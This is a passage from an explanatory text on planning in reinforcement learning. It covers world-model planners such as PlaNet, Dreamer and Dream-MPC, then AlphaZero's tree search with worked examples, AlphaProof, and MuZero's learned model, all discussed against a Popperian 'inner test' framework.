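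Li, Park and colleagues (2026) tried both uses in *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models*. Their model's encoder works in both directions, so it can turn any latent state back into an image without a separate decoder. In Flappy Bird, they used the cross-entropy method to choose actions, as PlaNet does. Their agent passed 100 pipes in all ten test games, while similar agents with two other kinds of model never passed more than one. In Atari Boxing, they followed Dreamer 4, starting with an actor that imitated recorded play and then training it on rollouts. The actor improved in all three training runs. They trained a separate model for each game, so the experiments don't compare the two uses on the same task.

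### Checking actions before a robot moves

Robotics researchers also use learned models in both ways. In the survey *World Model for Robot Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish models that rank a robot's candidate actions from models that serve as simulators in which a policy can practise. They argue that both uses require a model to show how the future changes with the action, not just to produce a realistic video. A planner could not choose between candidate actions if the model predicted the same convincing video for all of them.

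Some of these models predict a latent representation of what comes next instead of an image. Zidan and colleagues name one of them, Meta's V-JEPA 2, as an example of how large-scale training without human labels can produce a simulator for planning robot actions. JEPA stands for "joint-embedding predictive architecture". A planner can choose the actions whose predicted representation is closest to that of a picture of the goal. During training, a model could make every prediction correct by giving all images the same representation, so these models need an extra rule to prevent this.

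Li and colleagues tested this kind of choice with a simulated robot arm that had to put a mug on a plate. For each scene, they generated 50 candidate action sequences by adding noise to an existing policy. The robot carried out the sequence that the model predicted would end closest to the goal, without replanning. It succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 23% and 33% when it used two joint-embedding models. All three models were given the same candidates, so the difference came from how well each model ranked them.

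A planner can also work with far fewer candidates if the initial ones are good. In *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026), a trained policy proposes five action sequences, each three steps long. The planner adjusts each sequence once by passing gradients through the model, much as the first Dreamer adjusted its actor. It then carries out the first action of the highest-scoring sequence and plans again. The score includes a penalty for uncertain predictions, so the planner relies less on parts of the model that may be wrong.

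This takes 15 model evaluations per decision, compared with 9,216 for the sampling planner it replaces. On 24 control tasks, Dream-MPC could significantly improve on the policy's own choices and outperform the sampling planner. Spieler and Behnke tested it mainly with two other model-based agents, TD-MPC2 and BMPC, and also with Dreamer. The policies had already been trained for these tasks, but checking their proposals before each action still helped.

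*ParallelWorld* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) applies a similar method to larger decisions, such as where to move a camera or which object to pick up. A planner proposes several actions, and the system predicts what the agent would see after each. A verifier drops the unpromising branches, and the planner extends the others. The agent carries out only the first action of the preferred branch, then plans again. In 26 of the 28 categories of a spatial reasoning test, this did better than exploring one action at a time. On questions about changes the agent hadn't seen, accuracy rose from 71% to 90%.

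However, the system produced the branches in that test by running each candidate action in the actual simulator that served as the agent's environment, then restoring the earlier state, rather than by predicting the results with a learned model. Chen and colleagues explain that a learned model would have had to guess the information the agent was looking for. The agent could see around a corner without going there, so some of the improvement may come from extra observations rather than foresight. A physical robot can't restore the world to an earlier state. For robot manipulation, ParallelWorld uses an image generator to predict the result of each action, and Chen and colleagues report improvements there as well.

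### One model, two places for the test

PlaNet satisfies the first four conditions directly. It considers thousands of action sequences for its present situation (condition 1), scores them by predicted reward (condition 2), uses the scores to decide what to do (condition 3) and never carries out the rejected sequences (condition 4). It also meets condition 5, because it learned the model from its own experience. Early in training, simulation spares PlaNet few real errors, because it acts at random or plans with a poor model.

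Dreamer meets condition 5 in the same way, but it is closer to Dyna on the others. It scores rollouts by their predicted consequences and uses those scores to shape the policy it keeps, but it doesn't need to compare alternatives side by side. DreamerV3 scores an action relative to the critic's estimate for that state, and over many updates it will usually have tried several actions in similar states. The 2019 version can improve an action by following a gradient, without comparing it to another action. It is therefore doubtful that a single rollout meets condition 1, even though training as a whole explores many actions.

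The larger difference is in how the agents choose actions. Suppose again that a robot is at the edge of a table and its model correctly predicts that driving on would make it fall. PlaNet's planner would simulate driving on, find that it scores badly and choose another action. Dreamer's actor would turn the robot away only if training had already made that likely in such a situation, because the agent doesn't check the model's prediction of the fall when it chooses. DreamerV3 also samples its actions from the actor's probabilities, so it may occasionally take one that did badly in its rollouts.

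In Dolan and Dayan's terms, PlaNet's choices are goal-directed, while those of Dreamer's actor are habitual. These habits are unusual because they are learned from predicted rewards. If a reward changed, PlaNet could in principle use the new value as soon as its model had learned it, but Dreamer would also have to retrain its actor.

Dreamer's way of learning can still spare an agent more mistakes than PlaNet's. Dreamer 4 made no mistakes in the actual game during training, because its actor tried out actions only in the model. The model was trained on recordings of other players, so the real mistakes it learned from were theirs.

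Dream-MPC combines the two arrangements. A policy proposes five candidate plans, each is adjusted slightly, and a model scores them before the agent acts. This can prevent a bad action only if at least one of the adjusted plans is better. If the policy has learned to drive off the table in every case, the model may predict that all five plans end in a fall, and the planner will still carry out the one with the highest score.

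## AlphaZero: tree search with known rules

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, combined a trained policy with a search to play board games, using the rules of each game as its model. Dream-MPC later took a similar approach, in which a trained policy proposes plans and the agent uses a model to check them before acting.

The maze agent could check every route, but a Go program can't check every sequence of moves. A Go position has about 250 possible moves (Halina, 2021, *Insightful artificial intelligence*), so there are nearly 4 billion possible sequences for the next four moves. AlphaZero uses a method called *Monte Carlo tree search* to choose which tiny part of this tree of possible sequences to examine.

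### One simulation

At first the tree contains only the current position, called the root. Each simulation usually adds one position, in four stages:

1. *Selection.* Starting from the root, the program plays moves on an internal board. In each position it picks the move with the highest selection score, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. *Expansion.* It adds that position to the tree.
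3. *Evaluation.* A neural network takes in the new position and produces two outputs. One is a value *v*, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The other is the *policy prior*, a probability for each legal move. If the game is over, the rules supply the value instead.
4. *Backup.* The program goes back along the path to the root. For every move on the path, it adds 1 to the visit count and includes *v* in the move's average value. The sign of *v* changes from one move to the next, because what is good for one player is equally bad for the other.

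Each simulation is a rollout that usually stops long before the end of the game. The value *v* estimates how the game would turn out from there, much as the critic in Dreamer estimates the rewards that would follow the end of a rollout. Older programs judged a position by playing quick, partly random games from it to the end, and the name "Monte Carlo" refers to this use of chance. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined the results of such games with a network's estimate, whereas AlphaZero uses only the network's estimate.

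The selection score decides where the search spends its effort:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Unlike the Q of Q-learning, *Q(s, a)* is the average value that earlier simulations found after playing move *a* in position *s*. *P(s, a)* is the move's prior and *N(s, a)* is its visit count. *N(s)* is the total number of visits to the position, including the one that added it to the tree. The constant *c* sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried.

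The second part of the formula is a bonus that starts high for moves with a high prior. It shrinks each time the search tries the move and slowly grows while the search tries other moves. The Chessprogramming wiki traces the rule to a method that Christopher Rosin published in 2011, which uses rough predictions of the best options to decide what to try first. A contributor to the 2018 mailing-list discussion *PUCT formula* wondered whether AlphaZero's bonus shrinks so quickly because its training searches are short. A search of 800 simulations could end before it moves on from the move it first favored.

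### Choosing between two moves

Suppose a position has two legal moves, A and B. The network gives A a prior of 0.8 and B a prior of 0.2, but B is better. Every simulation through A returns 0.1 and every one through B returns 0.6, though in a real search the returns would vary. Let *c* be 1, and let Q be 0 for a move that the search hasn't tried. The root starts with one visit, from its own expansion.

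| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | A |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.28 | A |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.45 | A |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.49 | B |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.86 | B |
| 17 | 0.65 | 0.67 | B |

The search spends its first five simulations on A because A has a high prior. On the sixth, A's score is 0.1 + 0.8 × √6 / 6 = 0.43 and B's is 0.2 × √6 = 0.49. The search tries B, finds its value of 0.6 and stays with B. After 17 simulations, B has 12 visits and A has 5, so the program plays B.

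The eighteenth simulation would go back to A, whose score would be 0.6657 against 0.6653. The search never drops a move completely, so later simulations can still reveal that A is better than it first seemed.

The program plays the move with the most visits instead of the one with the highest average. Halina explains that visit counts are less sensitive to outliers. A move the search has tried only once could average 0.9 by luck, but a move gets many visits only if it keeps doing well.

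*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., *Science*, 2018) shows a search AlphaZero ran during a chess game. On move 30, AlphaZero considered advancing a pawn to c6, but after a million simulations it advanced one to d5 instead.

Traditional chess programs use *alpha-beta search*, which assumes that each player will choose the move with the best evaluation. A single large evaluation error can therefore determine the result. Suppose a player has ten moves that are all worth 0, but a neural network wrongly evaluates one of them at 0.5. Taking the highest evaluation gives 0.5, while a plain average gives 0.05. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) suggests that averaging suits neural networks because their errors tend to cancel out over many positions.

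### Learning from its own games

AlphaZero's network starts with random settings, so its first priors and values are useless. It improves through *self-play*:

1. The program plays a game against itself, running a search of 800 simulations before every move.
2. At the end, the rules give the result *z*, which is +1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 for a draw.
3. For positions from these games, training moves the network's prior towards the shares of visits in the search, and its value towards *z*.
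4. The program uses the updated network in its next games.

For each position, training reduces the sum

$$(z - v)^2 \; - \; \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln P(s,a)$$

where π(a) is move *a*'s share of the visits. (A further term keeps the network's weights small.) In the example, π is 5/17 = 0.29 for A and 12/17 = 0.71 for B. With the priors of 0.8 and 0.2, the second part of the sum is 1.20. It falls to 0.61 if the network learns to give 0.29 and 0.71 itself. The next search of that position would then start with B, without the five simulations spent on A.

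If AlphaZero always played the most-visited move during training, it would see too few kinds of position. It therefore picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, at least early in the game, and would play A in 29% of cases. It also mixes random noise into the priors at the root. The noise has a weight of 25%, according to settings from DeepMind's published pseudo-code reproduced in the forum thread *Alphazero news*. Without the noise, a move with a prior close to 0 might never get a visit, and the network would keep giving it a low prior.

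### Why the search improves the policy

In the example, following the network's prior gives an average value of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20, while following the visit shares gives 0.45. Training on the visit shares therefore gives the network a better policy, which the next search can improve further. Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber used a similar loop for the board game Hex in 2017 and called it *expert iteration*. The search is the expert, and the network is an apprentice that learns to give the same answers without searching.

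This improvement depends on the network's values being right. If the network wrongly rated the positions after B at 0.6, the search would train the policy to play B by mistake. The program would then play B often and lose, and training on the results of those games would lower the values.

A search can also be too short. If the search in the example had stopped after five simulations, every visit would have gone to A, and training would have raised the prior for this worse move from 80% to 100%. In 2022, Ivo Danihelka and colleagues proposed a remedy called Gumbel AlphaZero. It randomly draws several different moves, weighted by the prior, then divides the simulations among them and eliminates the weaker moves in rounds. In the example, it would have tried both moves. If the value estimates are right, the method improves the policy on average even with very few simulations.

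Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked out what the visit shares approximate. It is the policy *y* that maximizes

$$\sum_a y(a)\,Q(s,a) \; - \; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl[P \,\|\, y\bigr]$$

The first part is the average value of the policy. The second penalizes policies that are far from the prior, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also used to train PlaNet and Dreamer. The weight β shrinks as the search gets longer, so a short search stays close to the prior and a long one relies more on the values it has found. Each simulation goes to the move whose share would, if increased, improve the objective most. In the example, the exact solution after 17 simulations is 32% for A and 68% for B, close to the actual shares of 29% and 71%.

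Several model-free methods also improve a policy while penalizing large changes to it. Tree search makes similar improvements, but it can improve the policy for a single position before the program has played a move there.

### Results in chess, shogi and Go

DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game. The numbers of self-play games come from the 2017 paper, whose Go training run was shorter than the one in the *Science* paper.

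| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million (34-hour run) |
| Training time in *Science* | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero |
| Result | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | Won 91.2% of games | Won 61% of games |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs, and AlphaGo Zero was DeepMind's earlier Go program. In the matches, each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions per second, so it could search about 900,000 in those 15 seconds alone, compared with the 800 simulations it used for each move in training. Stockfish searched about 60 million positions per second, but AlphaZero beat it even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

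AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialized chips for neural networks, while Stockfish and Elmo used 44 ordinary processor cores. The AlphaGo Zero in the match had trained for 700,000 steps, although DeepMind eventually trained that program for 3.1 million. The chess result is better supported, because AlphaZero also won by a large margin against a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of opening moves.

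Researchers outside DeepMind have reproduced the method. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) describes an open-source version that won all 20 games against top professional Go players. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first program to show that a general method could also be strong, because earlier chess and shogi programs relied on game-specific knowledge.

### AlphaProof and later provers

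*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes AlphaProof, DeepMind's extension of AlphaZero's method to mathematics. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The board position becomes a *proof state*, which lists what remains to be proved, and a move becomes a *tactic*, an instruction that carries out a step of the proof. Lean supplies the rules, because it determines what each tactic leads to.

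*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains how the search differs for proofs. In chess, a player needs only one good move, but a tactic can split a proof into several cases that must all be proved. The tree therefore has separate nodes for these splits, where the program must choose which case to attempt first.

A proof also has no opponent, so AlphaProof can't get its training problems from self-play. DeepMind instead had a language model translate about a million problems into Lean in many ways, producing about 80 million statements to practise on. For a hard problem, AlphaProof can continue training on that problem before it answers.

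At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, according to a DAIR.AI summary of the paper. Another DeepMind system solved a geometry problem. Together they scored as high as a silver medallist, but this took several days of computation, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), while the school students who compete have nine hours.

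Some later provers still use tree search. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists Harmonic's Aristotle, which combines Monte Carlo tree search with informal reasoning and reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems. Others don't use it, and *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that they sometimes replace explicit search with reasoning inside a language model.

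The most elaborate version of DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus coordinates several language-model agents, which can call on AlphaProof as a tool. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that this version solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, including two that had been open for 56 years. According to Zhang (2026), in *DeepMind's AI System Explores Research-Level Mathematical Problems*, the simplest version, which relied mainly on a commercial language model and Lean, solved the same nine but needed more computation for the harder ones. AlphaProof's search was therefore useful but not essential for those problems.

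### How AlphaZero fits the five conditions

AlphaZero comes close to the Popperian picture when it chooses a move. It considers several moves for the same position (condition 1), although it may ignore one with a very low prior. It scores each move by the positions it leads to (condition 2) and uses the resulting visit counts to choose which one to play (condition 3). It doesn't play the losing candidates, such as the pawn move to c6 (condition 4).

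The predictions in condition 2 are only partly exact, because the rules don't determine which move the opponent will choose. AlphaZero uses the same network for both sides, so its search predicts that the opponent will play much as AlphaZero would. The value at the end of each rollout is also an estimate. Unusual opponents have beaten strong Go programs of this kind by reaching positions that the programs evaluated incorrectly.

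Whether search spared AlphaZero real failures is harder to judge over its whole history. Before it could reject bad moves reliably, it played tens of millions of games against itself, and in every game that wasn't a draw, it was the loser as well as the winner. These were real trials, since a game of chess against oneself follows the same rules as any other. But each loss used only some computing time and did AlphaZero no harm, whereas a rat or a robot could not survive so many failures.

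One could instead count the training games as simulated trials and only the matches against other programs as real ones. AlphaZero would then resemble Dennett's pilots, who make their mistakes in a flight simulator. On this reading, simulation spared AlphaZero many real mistakes, but much of what it learned in training still came from playing and losing games.

The line between real and simulated trials is even less clear for AlphaProof. When its search tries a tactic, Lean actually carries out the step, and the program can return to the earlier state if the step leads nowhere. A failed attempt wastes some computation, but it may still be useful. Mathematicians who worked with AlphaProof Nexus found that failed proofs deepened their understanding of a problem, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*.

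AlphaZero meets only half of condition 5. Its programmers supplied the rules, just as Winfield and his colleagues supplied their robot's simulator. But AlphaZero learned from its own games how to evaluate positions and which moves to examine first.

### Halina on insight and mental scenarios

Halina asks whether AlphaGo solves problems creatively by the standards psychologists apply to animals. Some ravens, for example, can get food hanging from a long string by repeatedly pulling up a length of string and holding it under one foot. A few manage this on their first attempt. Psychologists would call this *insight* if the raven worked out the sequence before moving.

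Psychologists often connect insight with mental scenario building, which means trying out actions in the mind, and with *domain-general* understanding, which means knowing about properties such as weight or rigidity that matter in many situations. A person who understands that a box is rigid can use it as a shelf for a candle, even if it has only held tacks before.

Halina argues that AlphaGo has the first ability, in the form of Monte Carlo tree search. It can examine a move without playing it and reject it if the simulations go badly. The bonus for rarely visited moves also leads it to try moves that have not worked for it before. She concludes that this fits Dennett's description of an agent that tests actions in a simulated world before taking them.

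AlphaGo lacks the second ability. It plays only standard Go on a 19-by-19 board and could not adapt to Tibetan Go, which gives extra points to a player who occupies all four corners. AlphaZero can learn several games, but each copy has to learn its game from scratch. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *AlphaZero* that AI systems often fail when a task changes even slightly.

Halina therefore denies that AlphaGo has the kind of insight found in animals, but she still considers it creative. It made moves that contradicted established Go proverbs, which changed how professionals thought about the game. She suggests that people may have been slower to find such moves because the proverbs that helped them learn also limited what they considered.

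In calling the search "mental scenario building", Halina compares what it does with what a planning animal does, and she allows that an animal's simulation might not be conscious. One might object that the phrase makes a calculation sound too much like thought. *Do submarines swim?* examines why people so readily described AlphaGo in human terms, and draws on the linguist Noam Chomsky to criticize how they interpreted its victories. Halina's claim is narrower than many of those interpretations.

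AlphaGo may also rely on past experience more than her comparison suggests. Its search can assess a move that the program has never played, but the values it uses come from a network trained on millions of earlier positions. The raven may likewise need experience with strings or similar objects to predict what pulling one will do.

AlphaZero can be a Popperian creature without domain-general understanding, though the lack of it counts against insight. Godfrey-Smith treats applying a general rule to new cases as a separate ability from testing actions internally, and none of the five conditions requires it. Lacking that ability does limit what AlphaZero's internal test can do. If a programmer gave AlphaZero the rules of Tibetan Go, its search would score finished games correctly from the start. But most of its simulations would end in unfinished positions, which the network would still value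 as if the corners had no special worth.

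## MuZero: tree search in a learned model

AlphaZero can search only if someone supplies the rules. The rules of Go are easy to supply, but nobody can write exact rules for how traffic will move. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, keeps AlphaZero's search but runs it in a model learned from its own play. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the source of the model as the key difference between the two programs.

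### Three learned functions

MuZero's model consists of three neural networks that work together:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{representation:} \quad & s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t) \\
\text{dynamics:} \quad & r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \\
\text{prediction:} \quad & p^k, v^k = f(s^k)
\end{aligned}$$

The *representation function* turns the observations so far, such as recent board positions or screens, into a latent state. The *dynamics function* takes a latent state and a possible action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The *prediction function* computes a policy prior and a value for each latent state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.

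MuZero searches much as AlphaZero does, with the same kind of selection score, but it uses the dynamics function in place of an internal board. To examine a pawn move and a reply, it applies the dynamics function twice, without working out the resulting board position. Video games often award points during play, so the search also adds up the predicted rewards on each path.

### Training without a target for the next state

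MuZero trains its model on stretches of real play. It computes a latent state from the observations at one moment, then feeds the dynamics function the actions that it really took next, one after another. This is called *unrolling* the model, and MuZero does it for five steps. Training reduces the sum

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \Bigl[\, \ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k) \,\Bigr]$$

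where each ℓ measures the gap between a target and a prediction, and *K* is the number of steps. (There is no reward to predict at *k* = 0, and a further term keeps the weights small.) The reward target *u* is the reward that MuZero actually received. The policy target π is the share of visits each action got in the search at that moment. The value target *z* is the final result in board games. In Atari games, it is the discounted reward over the next few steps plus the search's own estimate of what follows.

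In the two-exit maze, suppose MuZero already plays well and has just turned left and walked out with a reward of 4. Unrolling the model for two steps gives it these targets:

| Actions fed to the model | Reward | Value | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.6 | Mostly "left" |
| Left | 0 | 4 | Walk on |
| Left, walk on | 4 | 0 | – |

If the model predicts a reward of 3 for the last step, training adjusts all three functions together to bring the prediction closer to 4. The agent saw the left corridor on its way through, but training never compares that image with anything the model predicted. Any latent state is acceptable if the networks can compute the right numbers from it.

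Dreamer's model, by contrast, learns mainly by reconstructing images. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* presents not having to do this as an advantage, because MuZero's model can leave out whatever doesn't affect planning. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) looks for mathematical guarantees for MuZero's style of learning in a simple class of control problems. In its account, a defining feature of this style is that the model learns its latent dynamics only implicitly, by predicting costs, values and actions at later steps.

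### Two worlds that look the same to the model

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea an exact form. For a policy π and any function *v* that assigns a number to each state, they use the *Bellman operator*:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\, r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S') \,\bigr]$$

Here *A* is the action that the policy picks and *S′* is the state that follows. The operator adds the reward to the discounted value that the function gives the next state. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and functions if the operator gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in the set. The larger the set, the fewer models are value equivalent to the environment, and if the set includes every policy and every function, only a perfect model is.

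An agent usually doesn't need a perfect model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposed the looser requirement that every policy in a given set have the same value in the model as in the environment. Many different models can satisfy this requirement even if the set includes all policies.

Suppose the maze has two versions, each with a lamp in the left corridor. In the first version the lamp is always lit when the agent arrives, and in the second it is lit half the time. The exits still give 4 and 2. Once the agent is in a corridor, it can only walk on, so no policy can use the lamp. "Always go left" is worth 3.6 in both versions and "always go right" is worth 1.8, so a model with these values fits both versions equally well.

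The two worlds differ under the 2020 definition. For example, a function could assign 1 to the left corridor with the lamp lit and 0 to everything else. Looking one step ahead from the start, a left turn then gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in the first world and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 in the second. But this function isn't the value of any policy in the maze, so the difference doesn't count under the 2021 definition. An agent with such a model would play perfectly in either maze but could not answer a question about the lamp.

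Grimm and colleagues proved that if a model gives the right value for every policy, the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment. The guarantee holds even if the values are right only for deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. Leaving out even one of these can invalidate the guarantee, because the model may then undervalue the best policy.

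They also showed that, under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's training loss reduces an upper limit on the model's error in this sense. That explains why the loss is sensible, but a trained MuZero may still be far from the ideal because it learns from the policies it has followed, a tiny fraction of all possible policies.

### Results in 2019

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, using a smaller network for each position in the search. It used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. DeepMind also tested it on 57 Atari games, on a scale where 100% is a human tester's score:

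| Agent | Frames per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 (model-free) | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| LASER (model-free) | 200 million | 431% | – |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

MuZero beat R2D2, the previous record holder, in 42 of the 57 games. *MuZero Reanalyze* is a version designed to learn from less experience. It repeats the searches from old games with its latest network, which gives it better policy and value targets without new play.

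The learned model supported long searches better in Go than in Atari games. In Go, MuZero trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, but with up to 10 seconds it still matched AlphaZero, which used a perfect model. In Atari games, more search helped only slightly, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* suggests that the Atari models may have been less accurate. MuZero also played those games well using only its policy network, perhaps because the network had already learned most of what search could add.

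### Successors for chance, large choices and little data

The 2019 version has a deterministic model, which returns one next latent state for each action. Such a model is poorly suited to a game like 2048, where the player slides numbered tiles across a grid and the game then adds a tile in a random place. *Stochastic MuZero* handles this by splitting each step in two. The player's slide leads to an *afterstate*, the board before the new tile appears, and a random outcome then leads to the next state. The search tree alternates between points where the agent chooses an action and points where the program draws an outcome from predicted probabilities, as *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) explains for a related program.

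Stochastic MuZero uses five learned functions instead of MuZero's three. According to *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022), it averaged about 510,000 points at 2048, comparable to other learning programs. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, the paper that introduced Stochastic MuZero, reports that it also matched or exceeded the best results in backgammon and played Go as well as MuZero. The method in *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* similarly searches over both the agent's actions and learned codes for how the environment might respond.

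A second limit was that the original search considers every available action, which is impossible for a robot hand whose joints can take any angle. Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, introduced *Sampled MuZero*, which draws a small number of actions and searches only among those. The search has to correct for how it drew them, because if it drew actions from the policy prior and also favoured those with a high prior, it would count the prior twice. Hubert and colleagues proved that, as the sample grows, their corrected estimate approaches the result of considering every action. The method worked on two sets of simulated control tasks, and it still played Go well when it considered only a small fraction of the possible moves.

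EfficientZero, which did best in the two-hour Atari test, adds a training target that MuZero lacks. It trains the dynamics function to predict a latent state close to the one that the representation function computes from the real next observation. This gives the model a training signal at every step, even when there is no reward.

COMET, the agent in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), replaces MuZero's single latent state vector with a set of slots for separate objects and searches over those slots.

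### How far the model can be trusted

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested whether MuZero's model is value equivalent. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the actual rewards. In the maze, for instance, turning left and walking out is worth 3.6. A model that predicts rewards of 0 and then 3 would value this at 2.7, an error of 0.9.

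The models' evaluations of the agents' own current policies were very accurate over a few steps, but the errors grew steadily with the number of steps, even within the range the models were trained on. So the models were not fully value equivalent even for the policies that had gathered their data.

The models were less accurate on unfamiliar behaviour. In Cart Pole, where the agent can push left or right, He and colleagues checked all 256 sequences of eight pushes from each sampled state. The error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose, and the same pattern appeared in the other two games. The researchers also used models from early in training to evaluate the same agents' later, better policies. The errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, so a search using an early model might come across a much better policy without identifying it as better. The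 effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because those tests covered only five steps.

The last experiments measured how this affects planning. To isolate the model, He and colleagues replaced MuZero's value estimates in the search with random rollouts inside the model. They then ran searches with and without the policy prior. Without the prior, the search initially gave every action equal weight. It worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than with the true simulator, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

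Searches that used the prior did better. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, they improved on following the policy alone, but by much less than searches with the true simulator. In Breakout, they didn't beat the policy at all. A further test in Cart Pole showed that the prior helps partly because it keeps the search close to actions the agent already favours, where the model's errors are smaller. In AlphaZero the prior mainly saves time, but in MuZero it also keeps the search away from the parts of the model that are most often wrong.

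These were small agents, and an ordinary MuZero can also use value estimates. With those estimates, search did substantially better than the policy alone throughout training. DeepMind's Go results also show that a learned model can support a search a hundred times longer than those in its training. But that search also used the prior, so the results don't show how the model would handle moves that MuZero would rarely search.

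### Decoding imagined positions

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined MuZero's latent states by training it together with a decoder, a network that turns latent states back into images. They did this for 9x9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games. Adding the decoder made no consistent difference to how well MuZero played.

In Go, the decoded positions stayed accurate for a few unrolled steps but were blurry by step 20. In Breakout, the decoder couldn't show the ball even before any unrolling, and the paddle and bricks blurred as the model looked further ahead. The Atari predictions stayed close to the real game over five steps, the length used in training, but drifted away from it when the model kept unrolling from the beginning of a game. As in He and colleagues' tests, unfamiliar situations were harder. Positions from early in training, which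 the final agent rarely reached, gave worse images and larger errors.

A blurry image doesn't prove that the model has lost information it needs. The ball in Breakout covers very few pixels, so a decoder can leave it out with little increase in error. Guei and colleagues also found that the images became much sharper when they added a training target like EfficientZero's, but the scores showed no clear trend.

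In its Gomoku search trees, MuZero sometimes simulated illegal moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point or playing on after one side had won. In one tree, White completed a row of five after Black had already done so, and the model still correctly predicted a win for Black. Its value predictions stayed accurate for about ten steps beyond the end of a game.

Averaging also cancels out many of the model's errors. In Go, the model overestimated some positions and underestimated others, so the average over a path was more accurate than a single value. Longer searches therefore kept helping in Go and Gomoku. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, perhaps because the accumulated errors outweighed the benefit of looking further.

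### Testing ideas the agent hasn't tried

MuZero meets conditions 1 (candidates), 3 (selection) and 4 (sparing) in the same way as AlphaZero. It goes further on condition 5 because it learned how actions lead to consequences as well as how to evaluate them. That learning required many real trials. MuZero played 20 billion frames of each Atari game, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play.

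Condition 2 is harder to judge. MuZero scores an action by predicted rewards and values, which are consequences even though the model never predicts what the agent would see. But if the search looks only one step ahead, the three networks just turn an observation and an action into a score, which a model-free network could also do. MuZero differs from such a network when it searches several steps ahead, because it applies the same dynamics function repeatedly to evaluate a sequence of actions it has never carried out.

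The model is least reliable on these new sequences. An inner test would also be most useful for them, because a creature doesn't need to simulate an action whose results it already knows well.

Suppose a MuZero agent has walked right in the maze hundreds of times and has never gone left. Its model correctly assigns "right" a value of 1.8 but gives "left" an uninformed 0.5, and the prior for "left" is close to 0. The search will choose "right" whether the left exit is worth 4, 40 or nothing, so it hasn't really tested the idea of going left. The agent may still discover the left exit because its real moves in training are partly random, but it would then learn as a Skinnerian creature does, by going there.

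A cautious search is arguably the right way to use a fallible model. An engineer would be careless to trust a simulation far outside the conditions where it has been checked, and Popper's account includes controls that suppress some trials in advance. Caution need not stop progress either. When a search finds a small improvement on familiar behaviour and the agent carries it out, the new experience makes the model more accurate there, so the next search can go a little further. MuZero started from random play and became superhuman at Go in this way.

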